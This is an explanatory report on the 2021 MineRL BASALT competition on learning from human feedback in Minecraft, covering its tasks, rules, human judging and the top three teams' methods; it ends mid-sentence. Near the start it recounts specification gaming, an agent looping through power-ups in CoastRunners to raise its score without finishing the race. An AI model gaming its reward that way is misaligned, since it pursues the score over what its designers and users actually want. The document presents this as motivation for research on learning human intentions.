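# The MineRL BASALT 2021 competition at NeurIPS: participants, approaches and results

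## What the competition asked for and how it was run

The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competition was a machine learning contest at the 2021 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Teams built agents (programs that observe a situation and choose actions) for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a waterfall, penning up farm animals and building a house. The organizers described each task in a few English sentences and supplied no formula for scoring it. People watched videos of the agents and decided which had done better. The contest used a Minecraft simulator from the MineRL research project.

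The contest was about learning from human feedback, which means training an agent from information people give about what they want instead of from a hand-written reward function, a formula that scores the agent's behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behavior that gets the highest score. Feedback here covers demonstrations (recordings of a person doing the task), comparisons (a person's judgment of which of two attempts is better), labels and corrections. Some methods use comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which behavior people prefer and replaces the hand-written reward function.

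### Why the tasks had no reward function

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), the organizers' proposal to the conference, begins with a well-known failure. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop forever through power-ups worth bonus points, raising its score without ever finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent earns a high reward through behavior the designer did not intend. The organizers attributed the problem to training that treats the reward function as a definitive statement of what is best in every situation the agent could meet. They regarded it as only evidence of what the designer wants, and possibly poor evidence, which people could supplement with evidence in other forms.

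Methods for learning from such evidence already existed, but Rohin Shah, who led the project, started it because he was frustrated by the lack of good tests for them. Researchers usually took a standard reinforcement learning problem, hid its reward function from the agent, trained the agent on human feedback and then checked how much of the hidden reward it collected. The problems often came from Atari games or from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for simple robots.

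Shah and colleagues objected that these environments reveal the goal. In many Atari games a player who does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, and Burda and colleagues had shown in 2018 that agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward signal, tend to score well. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. Kostrikov and colleagues (2018) set up an imitation method so that the agent received the same reward, log 2 or about 0.69, at every step, whatever it did. It still reached a score of 1,000, about a third of an expert's, because an agent that stays upright also tends to score well. Hopper scores can presumably still distinguish a good method from a useless one, but an agent can get part of its score without an informative reward.

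Minecraft players pursue many kinds of projects, and the game's mechanics don't reward an attractive waterfall more than an ugly one.

The organizers also hoped that better training methods would help lawmakers regulate AI. A legislature cannot write a formula for "fair" or "safe", but with good enough methods it could require a company to train its system to match what a reasonable person means by those words. Their example was a recommender system that promotes whatever people predict would improve a user's well-being. They admitted in a footnote that people disagree about such predictions and that the method would match only some particular person's. They also counted the work as progress on value alignment, the problem of building AI systems that learn and pursue people's objectives, where a wrongly specified objective in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

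### The four tasks

Each attempt at a task, called an episode, starts in a generated Minecraft world. A biome is a type of landscape in the game. Each agent carries one snowball in addition to the items below.

| Task | Starting place | Goal | Other starting items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains biome | Explore, find a natural cave and throw the snowball inside it | None |
| MakeWaterfall | Extreme hills biome | Make a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it | Two water buckets, stone pickaxe, stone shovel, 20 cobblestone blocks |
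| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Plains village | Build a pen next to a house and enclose at least two animals of one kind (chickens, cows, sheep or pigs), without harming villagers or buildings | 64 fences, 64 fence gates, one carrot, one wheat, one packet of wheat seeds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Village in a random biome | Build a new house in the village's style and in a suitable place, without damaging the village, then give a tour of it | Stone pickaxe, stone axe, 64 each of 23 building materials and fittings, a few plants and flower pots |

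Throwing the snowball ends the episode, so the agent has to decide for itself when it is done. In MakeWaterfall, the agent's view at the moment of the throw also serves as its picture of the waterfall. According to AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse*, the official task page, the agent should give the tour of the house simply by spinning around slowly so that all the walls and the roof come into view.

The sources disagree on the number of water buckets. AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall* and the proposal list two, while MineRL's *General Information*, the simulator's documentation, lists one. One bucket is enough to make a large waterfall, but two give a player an endless supply of water.

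The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the world, along with data from the simulator on what it is carrying and holding. Much like a player, it can walk, jump, sprint, sneak, turn the camera, attack, and equip or use items. Teams submitted a separate agent for each task. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) later explained in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the organizers meant FindCave to be the easiest task and BuildVillageHouse the hardest. The organizers hoped that counting all four tasks would push teams towards general methods rather than tricks that work on only one.

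### Organizers, money and timetable

Seven of the thirteen organizers belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) lists them as Shah, Cody Wild, Steven Wang, Neel Alex, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan. Shah had finished a doctorate there and by then worked at DeepMind. Brandon Houghton and William Guss, two creators of the original MineRL dataset, were at OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University. Stephanie Milani and Nicholay Topin were at Carnegie Mellon, and Anssi Kanervisto was at the University of Eastern Finland. Sharada Mohanty was chief executive of AIcrowd, which hosted the contest.

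When Milani (2021) called for entrants on July 7, 2021, in *Participate in the NeurIPS 2021 MineRL Learning from Human Feedback Competition!*, the sponsors were Microsoft and OpenAI. The retrospective also lists Google, AI Journal and Open Philanthropy as financial supporters. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended a $70,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for the contest, under its program on risks from advanced AI.

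AIcrowd announced prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 for the top three teams, $500 for the most human-like agent and $500 for the most creative research. A further $1,000 went to people who helped with the competition: $500 for answering other participants' questions, and five lottery prizes of $100 for people who compared agents on the website. The organizers also offered $500 computing grants to participants who lacked computing resources. They approved 26 of 27 applications, for a total of $13,000, which was more than all the prizes combined.

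The contest opened on July 7 and submissions closed on October 15. The organizers planned to finish scoring by October 29 and announce the winners on November 12, but evaluation ran late. The top three teams had presentation slots at NeurIPS on December 9.

AIcrowd supplied the website where teams signed up, asked questions and followed a public leaderboard. Teams of up to six people uploaded their trained agents and the training code. AIcrowd's system then ran the agents in worlds they had not seen and posted videos of them for comparison. Site visitors and participants judged the first round. The top 50 entries were to advance to a second round. Paid contractors would compare the videos in that round, and participants would not be allowed to judge. The top ten teams from the second round were then to have their code checked.

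### The demonstrations and the baseline

Every team received 40 to 80 demonstrations of each task, or 160 to 320 in all. A demonstration records what the player saw and which action the player took at each time step. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so a three-minute demonstration holds 3,600 observation-action pairs.

Not all the recordings were good examples. The winning team's paper, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022), mentions that some players did not complete the task, and AIcrowd warned that some recordings run longer than the time an agent gets. The set was also small compared with *BEDD* (2023), a dataset that followed the first two years of the competition and draws on nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks.

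Teams were free to ignore the demonstrations. Most of the help in using them came from the baseline, the agent that the organizers gave every team as a starting point. It used behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning that predicts the demonstrator's action from the current observation. Training takes one time step from a recording and feeds the image to a neural network, which gives a probability for each possible action. The training program looks up what the player actually did and adjusts the network so that this action becomes slightly more probable. Then it moves to another step, and so on through all the recordings for that task. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that makes this sum as small as possible:

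−Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ is the image at step t and aₜ is the player's action. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. Once training is over, the network gets an image, picks an action, gets the next image, and carries on like that until the episode ends.

The organizers kept the baseline simple. It used only the image, not the inventory, and treated camera movement as a choice among a few directions instead of a continuous quantity. A team could train it in a couple of hours.

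On MakeWaterfall, the agent learned to go up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but typically did not make one. The organizers' explanation is that placing water is a tiny fraction of the recorded actions, since players spend most of their time crossing the hills. Suppose a player takes three minutes and pours water on three of the 3,600 steps. A network that gives pouring a very small probability everywhere loses almost nothing in the sum above, even though the task depends on those three steps. Nobody tested this explanation separately, and the organizers qualify it with "presumably", but it follows directly from how the method counts errors.

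The baseline also had no memory and chose each action from the current image alone. It therefore could not distinguish a waterfall it had made from a natural one. In the recordings, players facing a waterfall have often just made it and are about to take the picture. An agent that copied them in front of a natural waterfall would end the episode without having made one.

AIcrowd listed possible fixes on the contest page. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, would deal with the memory problem. To fix the missing waterfall, people could watch the agent and point out moments when it stood in a good spot and should have poured the water. Once demonstrations had taught the agent to do more than spin around at random, comparisons between its attempts could improve it further.

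### The rules

Teams could use almost any method, including writing reward functions by hand, scripting behavior, collecting their own data or combining all of these. Shah and colleagues called this approach "no-holds-barred" and chose it because, they argued, the real world places no restrictions on how people build AI systems.

The main prohibition was on extracting information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the official interface provided, even for use only in training. The simulator records the exact position of every block and animal, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would have no such record of its surroundings. Teams could not, for instance, use the simulator's data to check whether the agent was in a village and reward it for being there.

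When *BASALT* was announced, one reader on the web forum LessWrong found the contest less interesting because it allowed hand-written heuristics, and another thought that tasks as simple as MakeWaterfall might be solved by hand-written rules that would never scale to harder ones. Shah replied that this was the point, because people in AI safety claim that reward functions are hard to specify and so should be able to produce tasks where competitors may write one and still fail. Shah was less sure about heuristics in general but predicted that they "won't suffice either" unless a team put in more effort than learning would have taken. That prediction looks doubtful in hindsight, since the winning entry ran on a state machine (a hand-written controller that switches between subtasks when set conditions are met), although it also had learned parts.

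Training for all four tasks together was limited to four days of computing on specified hardware and ten hours of online human feedback, which people give while the agent is training. The proposal had suggested five hours of feedback per task, twice the final allowance. These limits let the organizers repeat the training at reasonable cost, kept teams from winning just by having the biggest network and the most helpers, and favored methods that use people's time well. Teams that wanted online feedback had to build an interface that a contractor could learn from a document of at most ten pages.

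To detect cheating, the organizers read the top entries' training code and ran it again. The submitted agents' scores still decided the ranking, and the retrained agents only had to behave similarly. If a team had secretly used ten times the training budget, or had looked inside the simulator and then submitted code that hid this, its retrained agent would have been much worse than the original. The organizers planned to remove every file larger than 30 megabytes before retraining, so that teams could not include an already trained network. Shah and colleagues report in the retrospective that they found no discrepancy large enough to disqualify anyone.

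### How people judged the agents

The organizers judged the entries in matches between two agents. For each match, they picked the agents, one task and one test world, and showed a contractor the two videos. The contractor, who had read the same task description as the teams, decided which agent had done the task better. Ranking the entries took thousands of these decisions.

The raters saw Minecraft at normal resolution, although the agents played from tiny images. During evaluation, the system rendered each scene in high resolution and shrank it for the agent. The resulting images differed slightly from those the simulator renders directly at low resolution. The difference was too small for a person to notice but might affect a neural network, so AIcrowd advised cautious teams to train on shrunken images too, although training would then take two to three times as long.

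Human judging is less precise. Shah and colleagues expected a second panel to produce similar results, but conceded that they would not be identical. They were less worried about raters with unusual tastes, because the teams' job was to please the raters, whatever the organizers themselves cared about. They also noted that this reasoning does not apply outside a contest.

To turn the verdicts into ratings, the organizers used TrueSkill, a system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill(TM)*, presented as a generalization of the Elo ratings used in chess. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each agent: an estimate of its skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. It also assumes that an agent's performance varies from match to match around its skill, by an amount β. The agent with the higher performance on the day wins. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026),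 the uncertainty and the day-to-day noise of both agents combine into a single spread c, and the chance that agent i beats agent j follows from it:

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / c), with c = √(2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into a 50 percent chance and a large gap into a chance near 100 percent.

Suppose two new agents, A and B, start with the usual values of μ = 25 and σ = 8.333, which *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) gives. The organizers did not publish their β, so this example uses the customary 4.167, half the starting uncertainty. Each agent has an even chance of winning the first match. If A wins, A's rating rises to about 29.2, B's falls to about 20.8, and the uncertainty of both shrinks to about 7.2. Under the formula, A then has a 76 percent chance of winning a rematch. If the same gap of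 8.4 points had resulted from many matches, and σ had fallen to 0.7 for both agents, A's chance would be 92 percent. At that σ, a one-point lead would give the higher-rated agent only a 57 percent chance.

Shah and colleagues report a typical uncertainty of 0.7 for the final ratings. Each task had its own ratings, which the organizers rescaled into normalized scores. The team with the highest average score across the four tasks won.

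## First place: KAIROS, a hand-written controller with learned parts

Team KAIROS won with an agent that learned to move around and to recognize what was in front of it. The team wrote most of the rest by hand, including the steps for pouring water, luring animals and throwing the snowball. Its members were Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory, David Watkins-Valls of Columbia University and Bharat Prakash of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They also won the prize for the most human-like agent.

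### Why the team gave up on pure imitation

Ordinary reinforcement learning was not feasible because the contest supplied no reward and allowed only four days of training. Behavioral cloning, which the organizers' baseline used, performed poorly, and Goecks and colleagues blamed the small set of demonstrations.

The team also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the agent's behavior from the demonstrators'. The other controls the agent and receives a reward when the first classifies its behavior as human. This makes up for the missing reward function, but the agent has to practice in the simulator while the reward keeps changing. The team found GAIL infeasible with image observations and so little computing time. They published no scores for the attempt, so it is hard to tell how close it came to working.

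The team then combined machine learning with hand-written rules. People already know that making a waterfall means climbing, pouring water and stepping back for the picture, so the team wrote that order into a state machine instead of training a network to learn it from at most 80 recordings.

### The image classifier

To decide when to switch subtasks, the state machine had little more than a 64-by-64-pixel image to go on. The team trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to attach labels to each frame. Twelve of the 13 labels mark something useful:

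- a cave in view, or the agent inside one
- a large body of water ahead
- a mountain in the distance, a wall too high to jump, or a cliff seen from a mountaintop
- open, flat ground of about 6 by 6 blocks
- animals in view, or animals inside the pen
- a good view of a waterfall, a pen or a house

The last label, "none", covers everything else. The images were too coarse to locate individual objects, so the network labels the whole frame, and one frame can have several labels.

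The team labeled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations by hand, using a program that moved to the next frame at each key press. At one frame per second, this would take almost 23 hours. The contest's ten-hour limit covered only online feedback, which none of the top teams used, according to Shah and colleagues.

"None" made up 54.47 percent of the labels, while animals inside the pen made up 0.81 percent. A network trained on those proportions could get most frames right by answering "none" and still be useless to the state machine. The team therefore changed how often each class came up in training, using this rule:

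P(class i) = 1 − Nᵢ / M

where Nᵢ is the number of labels in class i and M is the total number of labels. The 13 values add up to about 12, so they make sense only as relative weights. Divided by their sum, they cut "none" to about 4 percent of the draws and raise animals inside the pen to about 8 percent. Animals in view, a label more than eleven times as common, also gets about 8 percent. In practice the rule comes close to drawing the twelve useful labels equally often.

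The team set aside a tenth of the frames for testing but did not publish the classifier's accuracy. This omission matters because a single false "inside a cave" prediction would end a FindCave episode.

Some evidence from robotics supports leaving the decision to stop to a separate network. Watkins-Valls, who also publishes as David Watkins, had used the same arrangement for robots navigating simulated buildings. *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (Watkins, 2022) reports that a separate network that checked for arrival raised the success rate by 20 to 50 percentage points over a movement policy that decided when to stop itself. Without the checker, the robots sometimes stopped too early or went past the goal. Nobody ran that comparison on the Minecraft agent.

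### Estimating position from the agent's own actions

To bring animals back to a pen, the agent has to find the pen again. The rules did not let the team read the agent's coordinates from the simulator, so they estimated its position from its past actions, a technique called odometry.

Minecraft's walking speed is about 4.317 meters per second. At 20 frames per second, each frame of walking adds 0.216 meters. Sprinting adds 0.281 meters, and sprinting while jumping adds 0.356. The agent's heading θ is the sum of all its horizontal camera turns so far. If d is the distance for the current frame, the new position is:

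xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + d cos θ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + d sin θ

The calculation can be this simple because a player in the simulator reaches full speed instantly. When the classifier detects water, a cave, animals or open ground, the program marks it on a map at the agent's estimated position.

The estimate assumes flat ground and free movement. The team could not reliably detect when the agent was stuck behind an obstacle. If the agent pushes against a wall for five seconds, its position on the map still moves forward 21.6 meters, and every later position includes that error. Minecraft's animals also wander, so even an accurate map may direct the agent to a place they have left.

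The learned navigation policy did not use the estimated position, as Watkins points out, so the drift mattered mainly for scripted steps such as the return to the pen.

### From the climb to the snowball

The navigation policy is another convolutional network, trained by imitation separately for each task. Before training, the team removed all actions unrelated to movement from the demonstrations. This avoids the baseline's problem with rare actions, because a script pours the water and the network only has to learn walking, jumping and turning, which appear constantly in the recordings.

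In MakeWaterfall, the state machine goes through these steps:

1. The navigation policy moves the agent through the hills until the classifier detects that it is at the top of a mountain.
2. A script places extra blocks to make the waterfall higher.
3. The agent looks down, takes out a water bucket and pours.
4. It walks forward, away from the water.
5. It turns around and throws the snowball to take the picture.

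After the first step, the agent follows a fixed routine. The published sequence does not check that the waterfall is in view before the throw, although the classifier had a label for that. The state machine also makes up for the baseline's lack of memory. It reaches the picture step only after the pouring step, so a natural waterfall cannot trigger the throw.

In FindCave, the agent explores until the classifier detects that it is inside a cave, then throws the snowball. In all four tasks, a separate script takes over when the agent is swimming and gets it out of the water.

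To build the pen or the house, the agent looks for open ground and then repeats the actions a person took in one of the demonstrations. It ignores what it sees during the replay, so success depends on the site being flat. It also cannot adapt the house to the village, although the task asked for a house in the local style. After building the pen, the agent walks to the nearest animals on its map, holds out food, leads them back, leaves the pen and throws the snowball.

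### The team's own comparison

To find out which parts mattered, Goecks and colleagues compared four kinds of player. The hybrid was the full KAIROS agent. The "engineered" agent was almost identical but explored with random movements instead of the learned navigation policy. The third used only behavioral cloning. For the fourth, a human player, they used recordings from the contest's demonstrations.

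The team collected ten videos of each player on each task, 160 in all. Seven people saw random pairs and filled in 268 forms, saying which player had done the task better, which was faster and which seemed more human. They could also answer "None", which counted as a draw. The four players made six pairings on each of the four tasks, so each pairing got only about 11 forms per task.

The table gives the TrueSkill ratings for doing the task best and the hybrid's chance of winning a comparison, calculated with the TrueSkill match formula. The paper names the team's rating software but not its settings, so the percentages assume the usual β of 4.167. They also leave out draws. The last row averages the ratings over the four tasks, and its percentages come from those averages.

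| Task | Behavioral cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human | Hybrid beats engineered | Hybrid beats human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 | 56% | 11% |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 24.39 ± 1.62 | 70% | 63% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 33.89 ± 1.73 | 68% | 12% |
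| BuildVillageHouse | 19.83 ± 1.92 | 25.81 ± 1.66 | 23.81 ± 1.55 | 39.05 ± 2.53 | 38% | 1% |
| All tasks | 20.30 ± 1.81 | 24.21 ± 1.46 | 25.49 ± 1.40 | 32.56 ± 1.85 | 58% | 13% |

The paper presents the hybrid's overall lead as 5.3 percent over the engineered agent and 25.6 percent over behavioral cloning. Those percentages mean little, because the zero point of a TrueSkill scale is arbitrary. New players usually start at 25. If they started at 100, with the same gaps between players, the 5.3 percent lead would be 1.3 percent. The hybrid's chance of winning, which doesn't depend on the starting point, is 58 percent against the engineered agent and 79 percent against behavioral cloning.

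The lead over the engineered agent is also within the uncertainty, at 1.28 points when each rating is uncertain by about 1.4. The team got those uncertainties by averaging the values for the four tasks, which makes them somewhat too large because independent errors would partly cancel. After correcting for this, the difference is uncertain by about 1.0 point. The lead is 1.3 times that, which is suggestive but could easily be luck. The engineered agent did better on the house task, though that gap is also within the uncertainty.

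Even a clear win for the hybrid would have shown only that learned navigation beats random wandering. The paper calls the engineered agent a purely hand-designed solution, but describes it as differing from the hybrid only in how it explored, so it still relied on the classifier and its 81,888 labels. No version omitted the classifier, which may well have been the more important of the two learned parts.

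KAIROS's advantage over behavioral cloning is much more solid, at least for the waterfall. On FindCave the two were nearly level, and the official raters also scored KAIROS about the same as the organizers' baseline. The paper says that hybrid approaches, among which it counts the engineered agent, beat behavioral cloning on all 12 measures (three questions on four tasks). That is true of the KAIROS agent, but the engineered agent did slightly worse than behavioral cloning on FindCave, in both quality and speed.

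The judges also found behavioral cloning the least human-like of the four, although it was the only one of the three agents that learned everything from people. The team's explanation is that it had no script for getting out of water, and it evidently looked less human when it got stuck there.

### How the agent could outrate people

MakeWaterfall was the only task on which the hybrid got a higher rating than the human players for best performance. In direct comparisons with humans, judges preferred its performance 70 percent of the time, thought it faster in 90 percent of cases and found it more human-like in 60 percent. If those figures come from about ten comparisons, as the size of the study implies, a player equal to its opponent would win at least 7 out of 10 by chance about one time in six.

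The human baseline was also weaker than readers might assume. The team picked its videos at random from the contest's demonstrations, and Goecks and colleagues write that the players were not always "able or willing" to do the task as described. Other players took a long time to choose a spot and end the episode, while the agent started its routine as soon as it detected a mountaintop. A person trying hard to win might have done much better.

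The low picture quality may also have helped the agent. The judges watched 64-by-64-pixel footage enlarged to 512 by 512, whereas the official raters saw Minecraft at normal resolution. Blurred video makes it harder to judge how beautiful a waterfall is, though it is still easy to see whether there is one.

### What the result means for the debate about heuristics

In the forum debate after the July 2021 announcement, the commenter who singled out MakeWaterfall could imagine solving it without machine learning, given a massive amount of work. The KAIROS agent comes fairly close to that. A script handles nearly everything after the climb, and even the version that wandered at random got a rating of 23.16, not far below the human recordings' 24.39. But both versions needed a trained network to recognize the mountaintop, so neither shows that hand-written rules are enough.

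Before the launch, the organizers considered how hand-written rewards or rules might solve their candidate tasks, and they dropped a couple of tasks to guard against this. They kept MakeWaterfall, and KAIROS took first place because of that task.

The prediction from the organizers' side that heuristics would not suffice holds up better on the other three tasks, where even with its learned parts the agent had roughly a one-in-nine chance or worse of beating the human recordings. The prediction made an exception for very laborious heuristics, but it is hard to say whether KAIROS qualifies because the team did not report its hours. Labeling 81,888 frames and scripting four tasks is a lot of work, but the team got worse agents when it tried learning from the demonstrations alone, so learning would not obviously have saved them work.

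The contest's rules made some of that work necessary. During the debate someone asked whether a team could train a recognizer on images of trees generated by the Minecraft engine, and the answer was no. A team with access to the simulator's data could have labeled caves and animals automatically, but KAIROS had to label them by hand.

The KAIROS design does little to address the commenter's worry about harder tasks. A fifth task would need a new script and probably new labels. The agent was furthest behind people on the house-building task, which was meant to be the hardest. Goecks and colleagues claim that their approach has an advantage when experts understand the parts of a task and human feedback is limited.

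## Second and third place: obsidian and NotYourRL, agents trained by imitation

Team obsidian came second and NotYourRL third, both with agents that learned from the recorded demonstrations instead of following a hand-written controller. Obsidian consisted of Div Garg, a computer science student at Stanford, and Edmund Mills, who worked independently. NotYourRL's members were Alex Fries, Alex Souly, Chan Jun Shern, Daniel del Castillo and Tom Lieberum.

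Both teams trained a Q-function, which estimates how much future reward will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. The contest supplied no reward, so obsidian inferred one from the demonstrations. NotYourRL planned to train a separate reward model, but that part failed.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Behavioral cloning does not account for what an action leads to, so a small mistake can take the agent somewhere no demonstrator went, where it is likely to make another mistake. The Stanford AI Lab blog post *Learning to Imitate*, in which Garg explains obsidian's method, gives the example of a car that drifts off the demonstrated route and crashes because no recording shows how to get back.

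Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that scores the demonstrators' behavior higher than other behavior. The agent can then practice in the simulator and use that reward to correct itself in situations the recordings don't cover. The method is difficult because both the reward and the policy are unknown. Older versions guess a reward, train a policy on it, compare the result with the demonstrations and adjust the guess, so they have to repeat reinforcement learning many times. GAIL, which KAIROS tried and abandoned, is often unstable because each of its two competing networks has to adapt to changes in the other.

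Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the two unknowns with a single Q-function. The name is short for inverse soft Q-learning.

### How one Q-function gives a policy and a reward

Write Q(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in situation s. The policy follows directly, because the agent chooses actions with higher Q-values more often:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

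The sum runs over all available actions a′. The value of being in situation s is:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′)

V is always a little higher than the best Q-value, since the method also gives the policy credit for keeping its actions varied. The reward comes from the inverse soft Bellman operator, written 𝒯:

(𝒯Q)(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, and E averages over the situations that could follow action a. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so subtracting that discounted value leaves the immediate reward. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, Q-functions and reward functions correspond one to one, so a search over Q-functions covers every possible reward.

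Suppose an agent on a hillside can either climb or pour water, γ is 0.9, and training has produced these Q-values:

| Situation | Q(climb) | Q(pour) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the hillside | 2 | 1 | 2.31 |
| At the top, after climbing | 0 | 3 | 3.05 |
| On the hillside, after pouring | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

On the hillside, the policy climbs with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 percent, and pours the other 27 percent of the time. The reward for climbing is 2 − 0.9 × 3.05 = −0.74, and the reward for pouring is 1 − 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.38. Pouring has the higher immediate reward, but the agent usually climbs because the top is a much better place to be.

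Training finds the Q-function that makes this objective as large as possible:

J(Q) = E_D[φ(Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E₀[V(s₀)]

E_D is an average over the situations and actions in the demonstrations, and E₀ is an average over starting situations s₀. The expression inside φ is the reward from the previous formula, so the first term is larger for Q-functions that give high rewards to what people did. If training raises every Q-value by the same amount, the second term cancels the increase in the first, apart from the effect of φ. J does increase when training raises the Q-values of the demonstrated actions above those of the alternatives.

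The function φ keeps the rewards from growing without limit. In experiments where the agent practiced in the environment, Garg and colleagues used φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where α is a positive constant. It peaks at x = 2α, so raising a reward above that value lowers the objective.

Obsidian used the online version of IQ-Learn, in which the agent practices in the simulator during training, without human feedback. This version replaces the second term with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over situations drawn half from the demonstrations and half from the agent's own play. Training therefore includes situations the agent reached by mistake, which behavioral cloning leaves out. Like GAIL, the method favors what people did over what the agent did, but it needs no second network to tell them apart.

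IQ-Learn had also worked from images before the contest. With 20 demonstrations per game, it matched the expert on the Atari game Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, in about 300,000 steps. GAIL still played at a near-random level after a million steps, which fits KAIROS's experience with it. Minecraft is a much harder test, because the player sees only a small part of the world and a task takes thousands of steps.

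### What obsidian added for Minecraft

The team's main addition was memory, in the form of an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. According to Shah and colleagues, this let the agent learn behavior that similar agents without memory did not, such as swimming, which requires repeating the same action over many steps. KAIROS had needed a special script to get its agent out of water.

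The LSTM also helped in MakeWaterfall, where the baseline's lack of memory had been a problem. Obsidian's agent learned to stay near its waterfall and end the episode there. Shah and colleagues call this a significant factor in whether an attempt succeeded, but they don't report success rates with and without the memory. MakeWaterfall also benefited most from training the LSTM on longer stretches of play, perhaps because the agent has to remember something it did a while earlier.

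The team made three smaller changes that applied to every task:

- It removed all no-ops, the time steps in which a player did nothing, from the demonstrations. An agent that copies people's pauses may just stand still.
- It shifted the training images sideways by random amounts. The right action rarely depends on a few pixels, so this produces more varied examples from the same recordings.
- It let the agent end an episode only when the policy's probability of doing so passed a threshold, because the agent tended to stop too early.

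The threshold matters because even a tiny chance of throwing the snowball at each step would usually end the episode early. Suppose an agent draws its actions at random from its policy, which gives throwing the snowball a probability of 0.1 percent at each step. Over a three-minute episode of 3,600 steps, the chance that it throws at some point is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 97 percent. On average it would stop after 50 seconds. Any threshold above 0.1 percent prevents these throws.

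The team changed only a few settings between tasks. It adjusted the list of actions and the inventory data to the items each task provided, changed the network's size and the length of the LSTM's training sequences, and trained longer on tasks that looked harder. It converted camera movement and other actions into a fixed list of choices, roughly as one of the organizers' baselines did. This suits IQ-Learn, which can calculate V exactly only when it can sum over a finite list of actions.

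*Training Smarter Bots for the Real World* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that Garg and Mills had only three weeks to prepare and added no domain knowledge. The organizers' retrospective says "relatively little", which is more accurate, since someone had to notice that the agent stopped too early and add the threshold. Still, the same method handled all four tasks, whereas KAIROS had to write new scripts for each. The article also estimates that KAIROS spent about five months coding its knowledge of the tasks. That figure is hard to reconcile with the contest's 100-day submission period, although KAIROS certainly did far more work by hand.

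According to Stanford AI Lab, the agent was good at finding caves and making waterfalls and built decent pens, but it often failed to enclose the animals fully. Its houses were messy and incomplete, and it would abandon one and start another. Garg suggests that a better memory than the small LSTM might help. The agent once stacked fences into a skyscraper and once penned in a villager instead of an animal. In the official ratings, though, its pens did better against the other entries than its waterfalls did.

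AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the official contest page, lists obsidian second and has no category for imitation learning. Garg's post nevertheless credits IQ-Learn with first place in the contest, and a Stanford HAI article credits it with first place in an "Imitation Learning category". The Stanford HAI article also contrasts obsidian with competitors that used human feedback while their agents played, but neither KAIROS nor NotYourRL used such feedback.

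### NotYourRL's plan to go beyond imitation

NotYourRL wanted to start with imitation and then improve the agent using judgments of its behavior. The team mostly followed Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, who trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. Their combination of demonstrations and preferences beat pure imitation in seven of the nine. NotYourRL's version had five steps:

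1. Train a Q-network to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Run it in Minecraft and cut short clips from its play.
3. Label which clip in each pair is better.
4. Train a reward model on those labels.
5. Train the Q-network on the model's rewards, collect new clips and go back to step 3.

The Q-network's training came from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. Ordinary Q-learning moves each Q-value towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With demonstrations alone, this goes wrong because the recordings cover only the actions people took. The network's values for all other actions are arbitrary, and some will be high by accident. Q-learning would pick those accidental highs as the best next actions and spread them to earlier situations. Hester and colleagues prevent this with an expert classification loss:

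J_E(Q) = max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The maximum is over all actions a, and a_E is the action the demonstrator took. The margin l is zero for that action and positive for every other. Suppose the demonstrator poured water, pouring has a Q-value of 2, walking has 1.5 and the margin is 1. The largest value in the brackets is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the Q-value of walking is at least 1 below that of pouring. Training reduces the loss, so the demonstrated action ends up with the highest value and the agent copies it. When the agent starts to practice, new experience eventually overwrites old experience in its memory, but the demonstrations stay permanently.

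The reward model gives each clip a score, and the scores predict which clip a judge would prefer:

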